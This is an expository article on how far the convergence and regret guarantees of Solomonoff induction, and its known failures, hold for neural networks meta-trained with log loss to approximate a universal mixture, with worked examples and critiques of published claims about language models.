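# Which guarantees and failures of Solomonoff induction carry over to neural networks that approximate it

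## Solomonoff induction and networks trained to approximate it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever print another symbol. It still serves as a theoretical model of ideal prediction, mainly because its total error is finite on data from any computable process.

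Training a neural network to predict the next symbol in sequences from many processes pushes it toward a weighted average of those processes. If the processes were all the computable ones, weighted by program length, the target would be Solomonoff induction. Real networks reach such targets only approximately. Li and Teng (2026) ask in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how far the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for a network that approximates it. The same question applies to the ideal predictor's known failures.

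The answer matters because people who study the risks of advanced AI often reason about idealized predictors, which they can prove things about. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, notes that much work in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized reasoners, builds on the mathematics behind Solomonoff induction. Some of the resulting arguments are reassuring and others are warnings, such as the argument that hostile programs inside the average could steer its predictions. Each argument applies to a trained network only if the network shares the property of the ideal predictor that the argument relies on.

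### Predictors, log loss and KL divergence

A sequence predictor takes the symbols so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. A predictor $\rho$ gives probability $\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to the symbol $x_t$ at position $t$, where $x_{<t}$ denotes the symbols before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, $\rho(x_{1:n})$, so a predictor is equivalent to a probability distribution over sequences. Here, a source is a process that generates sequences according to such a distribution.

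Predictors are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to what happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and infinite for zero. Losses add up along a sequence. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is about as long, in bits, as the predictor's total log loss on the data. A predictor's regret is its total loss minus that of some comparison predictor on the same data.

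KL divergence is the expected version of that excess, when the comparison predictor is the source that really generated the data:

$$D(\mu \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_{x} \mu(x) \log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{\rho(x)}.$$

Suppose the source $\mu$ is a fair coin and the predictor always gives heads a probability of 3/4. Its expected log loss is about 1.21 bits per toss, and the minimum possible is 1 bit. The divergence is therefore 0.21 bits per toss, or 21 bits over a horizon (the number of symbols scored) of 100 tosses. In general, the divergence over a sequence is a sum of one term per step, each averaged over the histories that $\mu$ produces, so predictions after histories that $\mu$ rarely produces contribute little, however bad they are.

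### Mixtures and Solomonoff's prior

Suppose a sequence comes from one of several sources and nobody knows which. Give each source $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$, its share before any data, with the weights adding up to one. The mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

The mixture's predictions adapt to the data. Take two sources with weight 1/2 each, one that always prints 1 and one that tosses a fair coin. After the string 111, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the constant source from 1/2 to 8/9, because that source gave the string probability 1 and the coin gave it only 1/8. The mixture now predicts another 1 with probability 17/18. Its log loss on the three symbols is 0.83 bits, while the constant source has zero loss. The difference, called regret, is at most one bit on any string, because the mixture always assigns at least half the probability that the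 constant source assigns, a property called dominance.

Solomonoff's version comes from letting the sources be everything a computer can generate. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and the length of a program is its number of bits. Choosing the machine amounts to choosing a programming language, and the chosen one is called the reference machine. Now feed the machine fair coin flips as its program. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program gets about one chance in a thousand and a 20-bit program one in a million. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

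$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

This sum over programs is also a mixture over sources. The opening bits of a random program can describe a source, and the machine can use the remaining bits as that source's randomness. A source whose shortest description takes $K$ bits therefore receives a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the theorem that random programs and weighted sources yield exactly the same class of predictors. Any mixture of this kind is called a universal mixture.

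Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than one. Such probabilities form a semimeasure. Rescaling can make them sum to one, as a neural network's outputs always do. Li and Teng avoid the problem by including only sources that never stop producing symbols, with weights proportional to $2^{-K}$.

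### Why training on log loss targets the mixture

Memory-based meta-learning is the procedure that connects all this to networks. "Memory" means that the network carries information along the sequence, either in an internal state or by looking back at its context. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the training loop:

1. Draw a source at random according to the prior weights.
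2. Reset the network's memory and draw a sequence from that source. At each position the network predicts, sees the true symbol and incurs log loss.
3. After a batch of such sequences, adjust the weights of the network to lower the total loss. Then start again with fresh sources.

The network never learns which source it is facing, and the identity of the source appears nowhere in the loss. That omission does the work. Averaged over the whole procedure, the expected loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

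$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_x \nu(x)\,[-\log_2 \rho(x)] \;=\; -\sum_x \xi(x) \log_2 \rho(x) \;=\; H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The first equality swaps the order of the sums, which replaces the separate sources with their mixture. The second splits the loss into the entropy $H(\xi)$ and the KL divergence from the mixture to the network. The entropy measures how unpredictable the data is, and training cannot reduce it.

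The divergence is smallest when the network equals the mixture. This is the Gibbs inequality, which follows from $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Setting $z = \rho(x)/\xi(x)$ and averaging over sequences drawn from $\xi$ turns the left side into $-D(\xi\|\rho)$ times a positive constant, while the right side is at most $1 - 1 = 0$. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho(x) = \xi(x)$ for every sequence that the mixture can produce, which makes the mixture the unique minimiser. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, restate the result with two conditions, that the network must be able to represent the mixture and that training must find it.

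The argument doesn't require anyone to have chosen the sources. A language model's training distribution is whatever process supplied the text, and log loss pushes the model toward that distribution. Whether the distribution is a mixture of sources, and of which ones, is open to interpretation. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good definition of a "task" for text from the internet.

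### How frozen weights can still learn

Fixed weights don't prevent a trained network from changing its predictions with new evidence as the mixture does, because the mixture's prediction is a fixed function of the history. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the mixture predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12. A network that has learned this formula only needs to keep track of $n$ and $h$, so the histories heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state.

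Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a lattice much like the grid of possible counts, although nobody had programmed the network to count. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared networks with exact Bayesian solutions on several prediction and gambling tasks. They found that the two behave alike and have a similar computational structure, in that one can approximately simulate the other.

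A network of this kind is an amortized predictor. Explicit Bayesian updating would reweigh every source after every symbol, whereas the network does that work in advance, during training, and then produces the answer in one pass through frozen weights. On this account, in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, is how Bayesian updating appears in a model's behavior.

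### Three steps from the ideal to a network

The proof compares a perfectly trained network with the mixture it was trained on. A network in use departs from Solomonoff's ideal in three ways, and any of them can make it lose a property of the ideal.

Nobody can draw training data from the universal mixture, because there are infinitely many programs, and they may run forever or print without end. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a truncated universal prior, which admits only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a set number of steps or output symbols. The truncated prior approaches the full one as these limits grow, but at any finite setting it is an ordinary computable predictor. Sterkenburg points out that every such predictor loses the distinctive merit of Solomonoff induction, convergence on every computable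 source. He also warns that the word "approximation" means little here, because for any computable prediction method, one can choose a reference machine and finite limits under which it counts as approximating Solomonoff induction. A useful claim of approximation must therefore specify the machine, the limits and the size of the error.

The second departure comes from fitting, because the trained network $\rho$ does not equal its target $\xi$. The approximation gap $\eta$ measures the difference. It is the divergence $D(\xi\|\rho)$ from the proof above, which is the total excess log loss over a sequence, averaged over the training distribution. Li and Teng separate three causes: the architecture may be unable to represent the mixture, the optimiser may stop short of the best available weights, and the training set is finite. With finitely many training sequences, the exact minimiser of the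 training loss is the table of their frequencies. This table memorizes the training set and gives probability zero to every other sequence, so $\eta$ is infinite if $\xi$ gives any of those other sequences positive probability. Li and Teng show that the finite-sample part of the expected squared error instead shrinks exponentially as training sequences are added, though the rate may depend on the mixture and the horizon. Grau-Moya and colleagues themselves call the assumptions of sufficient capacity and successful learning unrealistic.

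The third departure occurs when the network is used on inputs unlike its training data. The Gibbs argument fixes the network's predictions only after histories that the training distribution can produce. After other histories, the predictions depend on the architecture and on chance details of training. Ortega and colleagues warned about sequences longer than those seen in training, and in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024. The full universal mixture avoids this problem because it gives every finite string positive probability. A truncated prior gives some strings zero probability, including every string longer than its output limit, so its predictions are also undefined after some histories. For a language model, nobody knows the boundary between the histories that the Gibbs argument covers and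 those it doesn't.

For any guarantee of Solomonoff induction, we can ask whether a computable mixture still has it, whether a predictor within $\eta$ of that mixture has it, and whether it holds on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The effects of truncation can mostly be worked out by proof. The effects of fitting error can partly be proved and partly be measured, on tasks simple enough to calculate the exact mixture. Behaviour outside the training distribution has to be studied almost entirely by experiment. The same questions apply to failures, which approximation can remove or introduce. A failure that depends on programs running for an astronomical time cannot arise in a mixture that cuts every program off early. The collapse on long sequences, however, is a failure that Solomonoff induction itself does not have.

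### Another reading: training itself as induction

A second claim is often given the same name. In the account so far, the network's forward pass imitates Bayesian updating, and any preference for simple sources comes from the training data. Other authors say the induction happens during training, and they treat settings of the network's weights as the programs.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. They build programs that regenerate a text $x$ from a compressed code, using the language model as the decompressor. The combined weight of these programs is a lower bound on $M(x)$. Lower log loss shortens the codes and so raises the bound. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply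 that the bound can rise without approaching $M(x)$, since the other programs that print $x$ may hold most of the weight. They add that minimizing log loss by itself only fits the model to the distribution that supplied the data. This second point is the Gibbs argument again, and it is right. Another difficulty is that Wan and Mei build the trained weights into the reference machine, so that billions of parameters add nothing to program length. This is very close to the freedom Sterkenburg warns about.

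Bushnaq states the idea more carefully, for a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings and updates on data. The learner's total error is at most the error of any single good setting, plus a small tolerance per data point, plus a term in bits that depends on how much of the weight space behaves nearly the same as that setting. This term is small for functions that many weight settings implement, just as the corresponding term in Solomonoff's bound is small for sources with short programs. The bound is attractive because it does not assume that test inputs resemble training inputs. But it is an open question whether a uniform prior over weights resembles a prior over programs, and Bushnaq thinks one half of the equivalence is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Ordinary training also ends with one setting of the weights instead of averaging over all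 of them, as the Bayesian learner does.

The forward-pass reading is supported by a proof and provides an exact target against which to measure a network, so we can ask precisely which guarantees and failures carry over. As Genewein and colleagues state, it describes the network at the end of successful training, not during training. It also does not cover behavior outside the training distribution, where a worked-out theory of induction over weights would be most useful.

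## What is proved about the exact mixture

The guarantees of Solomonoff induction all start from one inequality, which holds for any mixture of countably many sources. They therefore apply to the mixture that a training distribution defines as well as to the universal mixture, as long as the mixture includes the source in question. The stronger results need further assumptions, mainly that a source in the mixture generates the data.

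### Dominance and regret

A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

This is the general form of dominance, and it holds regardless of where the string came from. In Solomonoff's mixture, $w_\mu$ is $2^{-K(\mu)}$ up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine and not on the string, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$.

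Taking logarithms turns dominance into a bound on regret:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;-\; \bigl(-\log_2 \mu(x)\bigr) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The bound holds on every string of every length, including strings that $\mu$ would almost never produce. Sterkenburg therefore reads it as a form of optimality, treating $\mu$ as a rival predictor rather than the source of the data. If some predictor in the mixture compresses a text well, the mixture does too, using at most a fixed number of extra bits. For a rival with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the mixture uses at most 20 extra bits, which over a million symbols is 0.00002 bits per symbol. The bound only compares the mixture with the predictors in it, so if they all do badly on a text, the mixture may do badly too.

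The regret bound $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ counts the full length of the rival's program. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a finer bound for Solomonoff induction, in which the regret is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data. A very long program therefore gives the rival little advantage if it has nothing to do with the data. The rival can beat the mixture by a lot only if its code already contains a lot of information about the data, such as the answers to the test.

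### From log loss to accurate probabilities

Now assume that $\mu$ really generates the data. Averaging the regret over the sequences that $\mu$ produces gives the KL divergence from $\mu$ to the mixture, and an average cannot exceed a bound that holds on every string. Since the divergence over a sequence is a sum of one term per step,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[ D\bigl(\mu(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr] \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

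The right side does not contain the horizon $n$, so the same bound on the mixture's total expected excess loss holds for sequences of any length.

The last step goes from log loss to the probabilities themselves. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two distributions by their divergence. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the predicted one is $q$, then

$$2(p-q)^2 \;\le\; p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

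The left side is the squared error added up over both symbols, and the right side is the divergence in natural units, which are bits multiplied by $\ln 2$. For a fair coin and a predictor that gives heads 3/4, the left side is 0.125 and the right side 0.144. Applying the inequality at every step gives Solomonoff's convergence theorem:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{a}\bigl(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} \;=\; K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

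A nonnegative quantity with a finite average is finite with probability one, and the terms of an infinite series with a finite sum shrink to zero. So the mixture's next-symbol probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one.

For a source with a 20-bit program, the total is at most 13.9. Each step at which the mixture's probability for a 1 is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693 in the whole infinite sequence. A bound on the average still allows rare runs with enormous totals. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) bounds the probability of such runs for a closely related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Its sum over all steps exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu) + c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. In the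 20-bit case, this sum has less than a one in a hundred chance of exceeding 23.9.

When only the best guess at each symbol matters, we can count mistakes instead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, collects the known bounds on how many more mistakes the mixture makes than a predictor that knows $\mu$. In general, the excess can grow with the square root of the informed predictor's own mistakes. For example, suppose the source is a coin that lands heads three times in four, and its program takes 20 bits. Over 40,000 tosses, the informed predictor makes about 10,000 mistakes, and the general bound allows the mixture 1,081 more. However, this square-root growth arises only for sources whose probabilities lie close to 1/2, where the best guess is nearly arbitrary. The coin's probability of heads is 1/4 away from 1/2, and Leike's sharper bound for such sources allows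 only 55 extra mistakes over any number of tosses.

A predictor can make few mistakes and still give inaccurate probabilities. If a coin lands heads one time in three, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/4 will guess tails every time, just as a predictor that knows the true probability would.

These bounds do not limit relative error on rare symbols. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that prints a 1 at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}n^{-3}$ and otherwise a 0. With probability about 0.45, no 1 ever appears. After $n$ zeros, the universal mixture still gives a 1 a probability of at least about $n^{-2}$, because a program that prints $n$ zeros and then a 1 needs only enough bits to specify $n$. Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, as the theorem requires, but the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one grows without limit.

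### A source with a 20-bit program

The bounds are easiest to see when the source is deterministic. Suppose a 20-bit program prints one infinite sequence of bits and has weight $2^{-20}$ in the mixture. The program has zero log loss on this sequence, so the mixture's total log loss over the whole sequence is at most 20 bits.

Whenever the mixture gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit. This can happen at most 20 times. The same division works for any other threshold:

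| Probability given to the true next bit | Loss at each such step | Greatest possible number of such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | at least 6.64 bits | 3 |
| 50% or less | at least 1 bit | 20 |
| 90% or less | at least 0.152 bits | 131 |
| 99% or less | at least 0.0145 bits | 1,379 |

This argument doesn't use probability, since there is only one sequence. Counting directly also gives a tighter limit than the general theorem on mistakes, which gives 27 for the same case.

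The table doesn't show when the mistakes happen. The mixture could make all 20 at the start, or it could make the last one after a billion correct predictions. Leike therefore describes the convergence as both fast and slow. A sequence of all zeros shows the slowness. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that the universal mixture gives a 1 at position $n$ of this sequence a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. For a typical 1,000-bit number $n$, that is about $2^{-1000}$. The probability is vastly larger at position $2^{1000}$, because that number has a very short description. Such simple numbers never run out, so no computable function of $n$ that falls to zero can bound the probability of a 1 at every position.

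### Agreement about the whole future

So far the comparison has been between predictions for one symbol at a time. Blackwell and Dubins proved a much stronger kind of agreement in 1962, known as merging of opinions. An event here is any statement about the infinite sequence, such as "the next hundred bits contain a 1" or "a 1 never appears again". Their theorem needs absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. Then, with probability one under $\mu$,

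$$\sup_{A}\,\bigl|\xi(A \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(A \mid x_{<t})\bigr| \;\to\; 0,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. The supremum is the largest disagreement on any event at all, so the two predictors end up agreeing on everything at once.

A mixture meets the condition because dominance, $\xi(A) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(A)$, holds for events as well as for finite strings. The mixture therefore merges with every source in it.

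When the 20-bit program generates the sequence, the probability that the mixture assigns to the output so far can only fall as the output grows. It never falls below $2^{-20}$, so it converges to a positive limit. The mixture's conditional probability that all remaining output follows the program is that limit divided by the current probability, and this ratio tends to one. If the mixture's log loss so far is 19 bits, the current probability is $2^{-19}$ and the ratio is at least one half.

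When the data are drawn at random from $\mu$, the expected next value of the ratio $\xi(x_{1:t})/\mu(x_{1:t})$ equals its present value. A nonnegative process with this property converges with probability one, and dominance keeps the limit above zero. Once the ratio has settled, $\xi$ and $\mu$ must give nearly equal probabilities to whatever comes next, over any stretch of time, because a lasting disagreement would move the ratio again.

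Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than dominance. In an example of Leike's, a source prints 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and tosses a fair coin from then on, while the predictor treats it as a fair coin throughout. After $t$ ones, the predictor's probability for the string is only $(3/4)^t$ times the source's, so dominance fails for every positive constant weight and the regret is unbounded. But with probability one a 0 eventually arrives, and afterwards their predictions agree exactly. A predictor can therefore merge with the source even when its regret is unbounded. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity, however, is essentially necessary for merging.

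### Agreement about the next few symbols

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, compared this result with a weaker one. Two predictors merge weakly if, for each fixed number of symbols $d$, their probabilities for the next $d$ symbols come to agree. Kalai and Lehrer were studying how players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another. According to *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025), they concluded that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if the equilibrium play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs. Absolute continuity means here that the players give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the equilibrium play.

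The formula for a coin of unknown bias, which predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, merges weakly but not strongly. If the coin has two heads, then after 1,000 tosses the formula gives another head a probability of 0.999. The probability it gives to a run of a million more heads is the product of a million such factors, which simplifies to $1001/1{,}001{,}001$, or about 0.1%. Each single prediction is nearly perfect, but the probability of a tail shrinks so slowly that, however many heads have appeared, the formula gives zero probability to every future toss being heads.

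Philosophers call this the confirmation problem, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, count solving it among the merits of Solomonoff induction. Their standard example is the claim that all ravens are black. A mixture that includes the true source merges with it strongly. So if that source never produces a raven of another colour, the probability the mixture assigns to the claim goes to one, even though the data at any point include only finitely many ravens.

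The coin formula fails because it spreads its prior weight over a continuum of biases and gives none of them positive weight. Its regret against the best fixed bias can reach $\log_2(n+1)$ bits after $n$ tosses, which is 10 bits after 1,023 tosses and grows without bound. No predictor can merge strongly with every coin. To do so, it would have to give positive probability to the event "the long-run share of heads is $r$" for every bias $r$. These events are mutually exclusive, and no distribution can give positive probability to uncountably many mutually exclusive events.

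Solomonoff's mixture has the same limit, since most real numbers are not computable. Leike shows that the mixture never merges strongly with a coin whose bias no program can compute, which lies outside its class. But the mixture contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and its short-range predictions are accurate except in a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

### Sequences on which convergence fails

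The regret bound holds on every sequence. Convergence holds with probability one when the data come from a source in the mixture, so it can still fail on some sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that Solomonoff's theorem is a guarantee on average and gives no worst-case bound for individual sequences.

A natural hope was that the exceptions are all atypical sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Martin-Löf randomness makes "typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a source $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Equivalently, the probability that the universal mixture gives the sequence's opening symbols is never more than a constant factor times the probability that $\mu$ gives them. Textbooks claimed that the mixture converges on all such sequences, until Hutter (2003), in *An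 Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether this was true.

Hutter and Muchnik found an error in the published proofs and built a counterexample. From a universal mixture $M$, they define a sequence $\alpha$ bit by bit. The $n$th bit is 0 if $M$ gives the string extended by a 0 a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and otherwise it is 1. This keeps $M$'s probability for the first $n$ bits at or below the fair coin's $2^{-n}$, so $\alpha$ is random relative to a fair coin. They then construct a semimeasure $\nu$ that spreads the coin's probability over the sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order. Wherever $\alpha$ continues with a 0, sequences that continue with a 1 come after it in that order, so $\nu$ predicts the 0 with certainty. Mixing $\nu$ with weight 8/9 and $M$ with weight 1/9 gives another universal mixture. At a fixed share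 of positions, this mixture gives the next bit of $\alpha$ a probability of at least 2/3, while the coin gives it 1/2.

The regret bound still holds on $\alpha$. The new mixture's total loss never differs from the coin's by more than a constant. Dominance gives the upper bound, and the randomness of $\alpha$ gives the lower bound. The mixture gains when it predicts a 0 too confidently, but it loses that gain elsewhere, and the swings never die out. So a predictor can have low total loss on an individual sequence even if its predictions never settle.

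Hutter and Muchnik showed that some universal mixtures fail to converge on some random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture has this failure, so choosing a different reference machine does not help. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a predictor that converges on every random sequence of every computable source. This predictor isn't universal, because it doesn't dominate all the semimeasures in the full mixture. Lattimore and Hutter note that its rate of convergence is unknown.

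These failures matter little in practice, because the bad sequences together have probability zero under the coin, and computing $\alpha$ would require knowing which programs ever halt. But they show that the mixture can fail to converge on a particular data sequence even when that sequence looks perfectly typical of its source. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. On data from any computable source, they agree in the limit with probability one, since both converge to the source.

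### Dominance without simplicity

Advocates of Solomonoff induction often credit its success to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter base the method on both Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that is consistent with the evidence. Sterkenburg objects that the proofs use only universal dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

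He is right about convergence. The proofs need Epicurus's principle but not Occam's, since no step above required $w_\mu$ to be $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Any prior that gives every source a positive weight yields a finite regret bound, convergence and strong merging, even if it prefers long programs to short ones.

Simplicity affects the size of the constant. If a prior gave the 20-bit program a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the limit on the number of mistakes would rise from 20 to 1,000. The mixture would still converge, but possibly much later. No prior can give every source a large weight. The weights add up to at most one, so no more than about a million sources can have a weight of $2^{-20}$ or above. Solomonoff's prior favours sources with short programs in the chosen language, which helps if the sources that occur in the world have such programs. That is an assumption about the world, not a theorem.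 Ebtekar and colleagues add that even the word "simple" means little by itself, because any prior favours short descriptions in some code.

A network is trained toward a mixture in which each source's weight is its share of the training data. If a source supplied one training sequence in a million, the mixture's total log loss on data from that source exceeds the source's own by at most 20 bits, regardless of its program's length. This bound doesn't cover a source that supplied no training sequences, however simple it is, because it has no weight of its own.

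## What no computable predictor can keep

Solomonoff's mixture converges on every computable source because it includes them all. No trained network can do the same, however large or well trained. A network is itself a program, and for any program that predicts, a simple procedure generates a sequence that the program never learns.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. He proved that no method meets both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Let $p$ be any computable predictor of binary sequences, and build a sequence as follows:

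1. Run $p$ on the bits so far to get its probabilities for the next bit.
2. These add up to at most one, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. Append a bit with a probability of 1/2 or less, choosing 1 if both qualify.
3. Repeat forever.

These instructions are a program, so the sequence is computable. But $p$ never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per symbol. A predictor that contains the program for the sequence has zero loss, so the regret of $p$ against it is at least $n$ bits after $n$ symbols. The probabilities that $p$ assigns never converge to the true ones.

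The sequence can be very simple. The earlier formula for a coin of unknown bias, $(h+1)/(n+2)$, first gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the recipe picks heads. The formula then gives heads 2/3, so the recipe picks tails, which brings the formula back to 1/2. The sequence therefore alternates between heads and tails forever. After 1,000 tosses, the formula's total log loss is about 1,005 bits, even though a tiny program can print the sequence exactly.

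The loss is greater with a larger alphabet. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) must give at least one token a probability of 1/50,000 or less at every step. On a sequence made up of such a token at each step, the model's loss is at least 15.6 bits per token. If the model's prediction depends only on a fixed number of recent tokens, the sequence eventually repeats, although the period may be extremely long.

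Solomonoff induction avoids Putnam's argument only because it is uncomputable, so there is no program to run in step 1. A program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the mixture's prediction, but it cannot compute how close the current estimate is. Anyone who has to make a prediction must therefore decide when to stop. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, the procedure cannot be programmed.

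### What it takes to defeat a predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that even a good predictor misses some sequences that are simple enough to matter. The paper's predictors name a single next bit instead of giving probabilities, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. A program can print the diagonal sequence by running the predictor and reversing each bit it predicts, so it needs only the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions. If the predictor's shortest program has $K$ bits, the sequence therefore has a program of at most $K + c$ bits, where the constant $c$ is the same for all predictors.

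This gives a lower bound on the complexity of powerful predictors. If a predictor learns every sequence that has a program of up to $n$ bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a longer program, so the predictor's own program must have more than about $n$ bits. Simple predictors therefore can't learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but they can learn some very complex ones. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, whatever came before them.

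Legg also proved that the bound is nearly tight by describing a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits that learns all these sequences. Its program contains the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. At each step, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the data. Eventually only the $h$ endless programs can print enough, and those that disagree with the data have been ruled out. However, no algorithm can compute $h$ for every $n$, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but gives no general way to build it.

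A trained network's weights count towards the length of its program. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a description of about 16 billion bits, plus its code, so Legg's bound constrains it only weakly. Training can supply this complexity by transferring information from the data into the weights. The bound still rules out a short universal algorithm that learns every computable sequence without such information.

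Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the rival that defeats a predictor takes about as long to run as the predictor itself, because it only has to run the predictor and then confidently predict the opposite. So no predictor can have bounded regret against all predictors that run about as fast as it does. Adding the rival to a mixture fixes that one failure, but the enlarged mixture is a new computable predictor with its own unlearnable sequence. Repeating this makes the mixture slower without solving the problem.

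A network may never encounter its diagonal sequence. The sequence depends on the network's exact weights, so a natural process is unlikely to produce it. But anyone with a copy of the weights can generate it by running the network once per symbol.

### Arguments that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

No network can be a Solomonoff inductor, so the usual claim is that networks approximate one. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do so more closely than any other existing predictor. Their hypothesis covers both the predictions of a trained model and training itself.

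Most of Young and Witbrock's evidence concerns what networks can represent. With suitable weights, a transformer can emulate any Turing machine. Randomly initialized networks also seem to contain small subnetworks that already suit a task, and training may strengthen these much as Bayesian updating raises the weight of successful programs. Neither point shows that a trained network gives each program a prior weight near $2^{-K}$. They also suggest that a network could represent a mixture by averaging the weights of several networks, each emulating a different machine. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, and they acknowledge that the emulated machines would have to store their memories in the same neurons.

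Besides their argument about training, Wan and Mei claim to prove that a trained model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's. They write $\overline{M}(x)$ for the combined weight of the programs they build from the model to regenerate a text $x$. According to their derivation, the probability $\overline{M}$ assigns to the next token is roughly the language model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the length of the context. The factor is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

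Only the language model's own prediction remains, so the derivation shows that $\overline{M}$, which Wan and Mei built from the language model, makes the same predictions as the language model. To get from $\overline{M}$ to Solomonoff's $M$, they write an approximation sign without bounding the error. $\overline{M}(x)$ is a lower bound on $M(x)$, but a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and lower bounds on both do not determine the ratio. The derivation also doesn't depend on how well the language model predicts. If the coin formula replaced the language model, the same steps would show that the coin formula approximates Solomonoff induction.

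Wan and Mei support their theory with an experiment on choosing examples for a prompt. Choosing the examples on which a model was least confident of the right answer gave higher accuracy than choosing those on which it was most confident. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13.45 percentage points across all twelve combinations of model and task. This result may be useful for writing prompts, but it doesn't measure how close the models are to Solomonoff induction.

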